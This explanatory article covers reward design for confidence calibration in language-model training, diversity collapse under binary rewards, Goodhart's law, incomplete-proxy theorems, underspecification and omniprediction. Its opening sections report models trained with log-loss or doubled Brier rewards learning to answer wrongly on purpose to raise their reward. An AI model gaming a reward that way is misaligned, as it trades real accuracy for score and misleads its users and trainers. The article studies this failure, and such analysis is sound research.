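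In a toy task, the model saw up to five random draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next one. When trained with log loss, it learned to give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 almost every time. Its accuracy was 0, compared with 34.4% when it was trained with the Brier score. On HotpotQA, however, the version trained with log loss still had an accuracy of 59.5% and an expected calibration error of 0.07, so the bad incentive log loss creates doesn't always lead to this behaviour.

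### When models learn to answer wrongly

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found this kind of failure on ordinary datasets. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with many rewards, and the table shows its accuracy for some of them. The last two columns are for a version of HotpotQA from which they had randomly removed two paragraphs per question.

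| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log loss | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With a doubled Brier penalty, the expected reward for an honest answer is 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half. As expected from this formula, accuracy on the HotpotQA questions fell proportionally more on the hard ones. On DeepMath, the model stopped answering correctly altogether. But on the hard BigMath problems, where its chance of success was also below one half, accuracy hardly changed. Tan and colleagues do not determine exactly when a model learns the trick. They found no sign of it when they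 gave log loss a weight of only 0.19, which leaves an incentive only if the model's chance of being right is below about 0.5%.

They also connect the Brier reward to a quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a student should answer only when more than 75% sure.

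Suppose the model states a confidence q and takes part in the quiz for every threshold t below q. Weighting the result at each threshold by 2(1 − t) and adding them up gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. This is the reward Damani and colleagues used. Other weights give other rewards that also favour both honest confidence and the most likely answer.

Some of these rewards penalise overstated confidence more than understated confidence, and training on them generally made models less overconfident. The most extreme one gives q for a correct answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. It never favours deliberate mistakes, yet accuracy on DeepMath fell from 53.1% to 33.1% on easy problems and from 41.9% to 29.2% on hard ones, possibly because the reward gives the model little incentive to improve when it is unlikely to answer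 correctly. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 20% increases the expected reward by 0.10 under the binary reward, 0.03 under the Brier version and 0.016 under this one.

### Confidence in the model's own words

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the words it wrote, without asking it how confident it is. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* scores each answer by the average log-probability of its tokens. GRPO is a common training algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. During GRPO training, accuracy rose but the AUC fell, meaning the model became worse at giving its correct answers higher scores than its wrong ones.

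The paper shows that GRPO's updates match those of a pairwise loss equal to s₋ − s₊, where s₊ is the score of a correct answer and s₋ that of a wrong one. This loss weights every pair equally, so widening the gap in a correctly ordered pair lowers the loss as much as narrowing it by the same amount in a misordered one. Minimising such a loss need not maximise AUC, although this alone doesn't prove that AUC must fall. The researchers say AUC falls because training makes both correct and wrong answers more probable, especially on easy questions.

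To fix this, they use the logistic loss, which gives misordered pairs more weight. They also discard correct answers to which the original model assigned very low probability, because these are probably lucky guesses, and wrong answers to which it assigned very high probability, because these are probably near misses. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, this raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.79 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.63 to 0.78 for a smaller one, with accuracy similar to GRPO's or better. When the system used these scores to choose among several answers, the larger model solved 38.3% of the 60 problems from two years of the AIME, compared with 33.3% after GRPO, a difference of three problems.

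The repair restores only the order of the scores, so anyone who needs the probability that an answer is correct still has to fit a calibration map.

### How training concentrates the answers

The binary reward can also reduce the variety of a model's answers, like the metric that favoured the all-romance film list. If a patient's symptoms leave a 60% chance of one illness and a 40% chance of another, a model gets the highest expected reward by always naming the first.

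When several answers are correct, such as different programs that do the same job, they all earn the same reward. Training can still favour the most common one, because the model learns from answers it samples itself. In Razin and colleagues' simplified language model, for example, a correct answer with a probability of 0.6 gains three times as fast as one with a probability of 0.2, so the rarer one's share of the correct answers shrinks.

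### Many attempts per question

Researchers often test for lost variety by letting a model try each problem k times and counting the problem as solved if any attempt is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Training can make a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it in many. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving one problem on each attempt and a 2% chance of solving another. Its average pass@1 is 26%, and with 256 attempts at each it will almost certainly solve both. If training changes the chances to 90% and 0.05%, the average pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@256 on the second problem falls to 12%. That drop matters when a program can check many attempts and keep a correct one.

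In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observed such a decline in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on competition mathematics. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

In 2025, Yue and colleagues used declines like this to argue that the binary reward doesn't teach a model to solve anything new, but only makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already find. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) suggests that standard training might be limited in this way because it has no successful reasoning to reinforce when none of the sampled answers to a problem is correct. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that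 the losses occur mainly on problems the original model solved only occasionally.

Chen and colleagues reply that a model can learn to solve new problems even when its pass@256 falls, because it may lose more solutions than it gains. They counted a problem as unsolvable if the original model failed all 256 attempts. Training made some of these problems solvable but made a larger number of others unsolvable. When they trained only on problems with no correct answer among eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's level on difficult benchmarks. All the sampled answers to such problems are wrong, so this training works by making wrong answers less likely.

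They explain the usual decline this way: a model with a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem is already almost certain to solve it within 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can still concentrate the model's answers. They overstate this point by treating every problem with one success in eight attempts as already solved. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% produces at least one success in eight attempts about 4% of the time, and its pass@256 is only 72%.

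Chance also affects the count of newly solvable problems. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem will fail all 256 attempts 60% of the time, so some problems would seem to become solvable and others unsolvable even if the model didn't change. The experiment with restricted training is therefore better evidence than this count that the binary reward can produce new solutions.

The distinction between new skills and better use of old ones may also be less sharp. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving existing skills can make previously unsolvable problems solvable, because errors compound over long chains of reasoning. If a solution has 20 steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole solution succeeds about 1% of the time. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the solution succeeds about 36% of the time.

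A survey from February, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the dispute unresolved. In November, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concluded that training changes which answers a model gives but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. Results from small models such as the one Chen and colleagues trained may not apply to the far larger leading models.

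### Training for several answers

Developers can reward variety directly. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one response, with a reward equal to the number of correct answers. They compared it with a model trained on single answers, which they either sampled three times or asked for three answers at once. The medical task was to name illnesses that fit a patient's symptoms, and often several were correct.

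| Training and use | Medical: correct answers per set | Medical: accuracy of one answer | Coding: correct answers per set | Coding: accuracy of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers, sampled three times | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Single answers, asked for three | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Three answers | 0.79 | 0.42 | 1.35 | 0.49 |

When a model writes a set of answers in one response, the accuracy columns use the first answer. The model trained to give three answers produced more correct ones in both tasks. In medicine, this training lowered the accuracy of the first answer from 0.50 to 0.42, but asking the other model for three answers also lowered it, so the loss may come from answering in sets rather than from the new reward. In coding, the first answer became much more accurate, and the three programs together used less than half as many tokens as three separate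 samples.

When each model gave 30 answers to the same medical question, the one trained for three answers named about eight different illnesses on average and the other about four. Part of this difference arose because the three-answer model's reward also required the answers within each response to differ. The test did not include the untrained model, so the result doesn't show how much variety the binary reward had removed.

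Puri and colleagues also trained a version that stated a confidence for each of its three answers, using a Brier penalty averaged over the answers. In medicine, the ECE of its first answer was 0.01, about the same as the 0.02 of a single-answer model trained with the Brier penalty. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the ECE of its first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model. The three confidences tended to add up to 100%, even though the correct answer was among the three less than 30% of the time.

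## When optimising a partial measure damages what it omits

A developer can usually correct the probabilities of a model trained for AUC, but ranking films purely by accuracy removes variety from the list. The difference depends mainly on whether improving the metric requires giving up some of the omitted quality. Even when it doesn't, that quality can suffer if nothing else in training protects it.

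### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. A popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

- Regressional: a high value of an imperfect measure partly reflects error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, which yields players who are less exceptional at basketball than they are tall.
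- Extremal: the measure tracks the goal only within the usual range. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds above its design limit.
- Causal: changing the measure doesn't change the goal. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length. As *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains, selecting answers by its scores then makes them longer but no better.
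- Adversarial: other people manipulate the measure, like the students who rewrote web pages to move them up the search rankings.

The harm from selecting on a noisy measure depends on how its errors are distributed. Suppose the measure is the goal plus an independent error, where the goal and the error are both normally distributed with mean 0 and the same spread. The expected goal is then half the measure, so a higher measure still means a higher goal on average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that rare, very large errors can reverse this among the top cases, so that a higher measure goes with a lower goal.

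For example, suppose the quality of videos on a site follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The site measures quality exactly, except that 1% of videos have misleading titles that add 10 points to their scores. The videos that score above 2 have an average quality of 1.6. If the site raises the cut-off to 5, almost only the misleading videos remain, and average quality falls to about 0. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this the strong regime, in which further optimisation harms the goal, and distinguishes it from the weak regime, in which further optimisation stops helping.

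### Goods that share a budget

A measure can also be exact but incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective, the proxy, includes only some of them. They assume that:

- the person always prefers more of each attribute;
- one constraint limits all the attributes together, so more of one leaves less room for the others;
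- each attribute has a lowest possible value;
- the proxy rises with each attribute it includes, and the machine raises the proxy as far as it can.

Under these assumptions, if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. This would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

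Suppose there are 10 units to divide between two goods, and the value of a division is the sum of the two square roots. An even split is worth √5 + √5 = 4.47. A machine that optimises only the first good gives it all 10 units, which is worth √10 = 3.16. But the total value may rise before it falls. If the machine starts with 1 unit of the first good and 9 of the second, the value rises from 4 to 4.47 at the even split, then drops back to 4 when the first good has 9 units and the second has 1. It falls below its starting value only after that point.

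The loss is limited here because the second good can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions for unlimited losses. First, for any level of value, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a bounded set, so that going too far in any direction leads to states that are either infeasible or worse than that level. Second, the minimum of an omitted attribute must be low enough. Suppose, for example, that x units of a good contribute 1 − exp(−x), which falls steeply when x is negative. An even split of the 10 units is worth 1.99. Optimising the first good alone yields 1.00 if the second can fall to 0, −5.4 if it can fall to −2, and −146 if it can fall to −5.

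Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a content recommender whose value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. Total value is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. Optimising a proxy that counts only ad revenue and engagement quality raises those two to 7.07 each and lowers the others to 0, for a total of 14.1. They say the example meets the conditions of the main theorem, but the loss is limited because the square of a negative attribute also counts towards the limit of 100.

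### Why the shared budget matters

The proof depends on the shared constraint. If each good had its own budget of 10 units, the machine could maximise the first without taking anything from the second. A list of ten recommendations has a shared constraint, since every added romance displaces another film. The order of a model's scores and their scale as probabilities have no such constraint, because a strictly increasing map can correct the scale without changing the order. Improving one may still worsen the other if a small network can't represent both well.

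The theorem doesn't cover soft Dice, which harms calibration by rewarding extreme probabilities, not by omitting them.

Many good qualities improve together, as viewing time and the number of titles played did in the Netflix experiment. This is compatible with the theorem, which describes where optimisation ends. While a system is still inefficient, an improvement can increase every attribute at once. Once no such improvements are left, increasing one attribute must reduce another. The theorem can't be used to determine how close any real system is to that point.

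### Remedies and proxies that omit nothing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is also a gain in true value, but this is difficult when nobody can list those attributes. The second is for the person to keep updating the proxy, which at each step should include the attributes with the highest sensitivity. An attribute's sensitivity is the extra value from a small increase in it, divided by how much of the constraint that increase uses up.

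With 1 unit of the first good and 9 of the second, the sensitivities are 1/(2√1) = 0.50 and 1/(2√9) = 0.17, so the proxy should be the first good until the two sensitivities are equal at 5 units each. This works only if the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the proxy updates. A wasteful machine could destroy a lot of the second good for a tiny gain in the first.

The model covers only proxies that leave something out. Neth (2026) suggests in *Against Proxy Optimization* also studying proxies that include every attribute but are simpler than the true values. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that even a proxy that rises with every attribute can cause harm. At least one such proxy leads to the worst state on the frontier, the set of states where no attribute can increase without another falling.

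In the ten-unit example, the proxy 2x + y includes both goods. But a unit of x always adds more to the proxy than a unit of y, so the machine puts everything into x, and the value is again 3.16. The proxy 2√x + √y gives x the same extra weight but keeps the diminishing returns. Its optimum is 8 units of x and 2 of y, which has a value of 4.24, only 5% below the best. Misjudging the weights loses much less value here than leaving out the diminishing returns.

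Cross and colleagues also show that a proxy can agree with the true values almost everywhere and still be highest at the worst possible state. They acknowledge that the proxy in their proof is unnatural, and they prove only that harmful proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

They recommend considering machines that optimise less strongly, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the top share of options. A quantilizer choosing from the fifth of divisions with the most of the first good would give an average value of 3.94 instead of 3.16.

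### Many models with the same score

Models that do equally well on a metric may differ greatly in qualities the metric ignores. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used in training, then determine which of these models the developer gets.

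In the early stages of an epidemic, for example, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long people stay infectious. A disease with β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 0.7 per day and D = 2 days, so the early data fit both equally well. But in the standard model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and only about 5% at the peak of the second.

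To look for the same problem in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. They also trained 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, starting from the same pretrained network. They tested all 80 models on ordinary images and altered versions of them. The table shows average accuracy and the standard deviation between copies, in percentage points.

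| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on the originals. A copy's accuracy on the original images poorly predicted its accuracy on altered ones, so choosing the copy that did best on the originals would not have solved the problem.

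Calibration can vary in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in retinal photographs. Two had almost identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on a fifth.

The problem persists in recent models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model six times with different random seeds. The share of words it got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those used in training, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection. The version that did best on the familiar recordings did worst on Common Voice. Roughly doubling the training data and making it more varied reduced but did not eliminate the seed's effect on differences between demographic groups.

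Underspecification need not involve a trade-off. Some of the equally accurate models may also be robust, so a developer who tests for robustness can choose one of them without losing ordinary accuracy, though it is hard to know what to test. The problem also arises with proper scoring rules, not just ranking and threshold metrics, because a score measured on familiar data can't show how a model will behave on images from a new camera.

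### When a proper loss gives calibration

Proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities, but training on one doesn't guarantee calibration. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple counterexample. Half the cases are negative, with a feature x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of being positive is therefore 0 when x is below −1, 50% when x is between −1 and 1, and 100% when x is above 1.

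Logistic regression can fit only a smooth S-shaped curve to these three steps. The curve with the lowest log loss is about 1/(1 + exp(−1.45x)), which gives cases at x = 0.76 a probability of 75%, although only 50% of them are positive. Predicting 50% for everyone would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher log loss.

Błasiok and colleagues show that, for a strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no map applied to its predictions could lower the expected loss. For example, if 50% of the cases given a 75% prediction are positive, changing that prediction to 50% lowers the expected loss. In a calibrated model, each prediction already equals the observed frequency of positives among the cases that receive it, which is the best single value for those cases. The model's loss may still be far from the lowest possible, because the model may fail to tell many cases apart.

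They also prove an approximate version for the Brier score, which considers only maps whose corrections change gradually with the prediction:

(calibration error)² ≤ largest possible reduction in the Brier score ≤ 2 × calibration error

Calibration error here means a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE). If no gradual map applied to the model's predictions can lower the Brier score by more than 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01.

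This may explain why large networks are often well calibrated without any correction. A few extra layers can apply a gradual map to a network's predictions, so a network trained until no easy improvement remains has probably already made that correction. Logistic regression can't do this, because its log-odds must be a weighted sum of the features. The argument also requires a low loss on new data. Older image classifiers memorised small training sets, so their training loss could be very low even though a simple map would still have reduced their test loss.

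### One predictor for many later objectives

Developers often don't know in advance what decisions people will base on a model. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of predicting an infectious disease, where a mistake matters more if the person works in a nursing home than if they want to go for a walk. The paper proposes training one predictor, an omnipredictor, that can be used with many loss functions chosen after training. For each loss, a simple rule turns the predicted probability into an action, without further access to the data. The resulting actions must do almost as well on that loss as the best model in a chosen comparison class, such as a set of simple classifiers, even if that model was trained for that loss.

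A model trained for one objective can lose information needed for another. In one example, cases have two features, and the probability of a positive is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best rule is to predict positive when the score x₁ − x₂ is above 0. But a case with features 0.1 and 0.4 has the same score, −0.3, as one with 0.7 and 1.0, although their probabilities are 20% and 41%. If missing a positive later becomes three times as bad as a false alarm, the best probability cut-off is 25%, so only the second case should be predicted positive. Platt scaling and isotonic regression can't separate the two cases, because both methods use only the score.

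Gopalan and colleagues show that multicalibration is enough for omniprediction with a broad class of losses. A multicalibrated model is calibrated both overall and within many overlapping groups of cases. Their more general definition requires that, among cases with the same prediction, the output of each model in the comparison class has almost no correlation with the outcome.

The proof compares the omnipredictor with any rival from that class:

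1. Take all the cases that the omnipredictor gives a probability of 30%. The rival's outputs are uncorrelated with the outcomes among these cases, so their average is the same for positives and negatives.
2. If the loss is convex, replacing the rival's varying outputs with their average can't increase the expected loss.
3. The best single action for the whole group depends only on the share of positives, which is 30%. The omnipredictor's rule chooses that action, so the rival can't do better.

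The second step needs a convex loss, and Gopalan and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail without one. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a later theorem that also covers non-convex losses. The theorem requires ordinary calibration and multiaccuracy. Multiaccuracy means that the prediction errors average to zero under many weightings of the cases. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) points out that omniprediction can require a lot of data, because checking calibration at a given prediction takes many cases with that prediction.

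### What probabilities for single cases leave out

Neither theory guarantees good behaviour on unfamiliar data. Both describe the population the training data came from, so a model can meet their conditions there and still be miscalibrated on, for example, photographs from a new camera.

The main omniprediction theorem also covers only losses that average over single cases. The variety of a list depends on how its items combine, which even perfect probabilities for single items don't reveal. Suppose a user is equally likely to want a romance or an action film tonight, and will like a film exactly when it's the genre they want. Each film then has a 50% chance of being liked. A list of two romances has a 50% chance of containing a film the user likes, while a list with one film of each genre is certain to contain one. The individual probabilities are the same in both lists, so no calibration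 map or rule applied to one film at a time can show which list is better.
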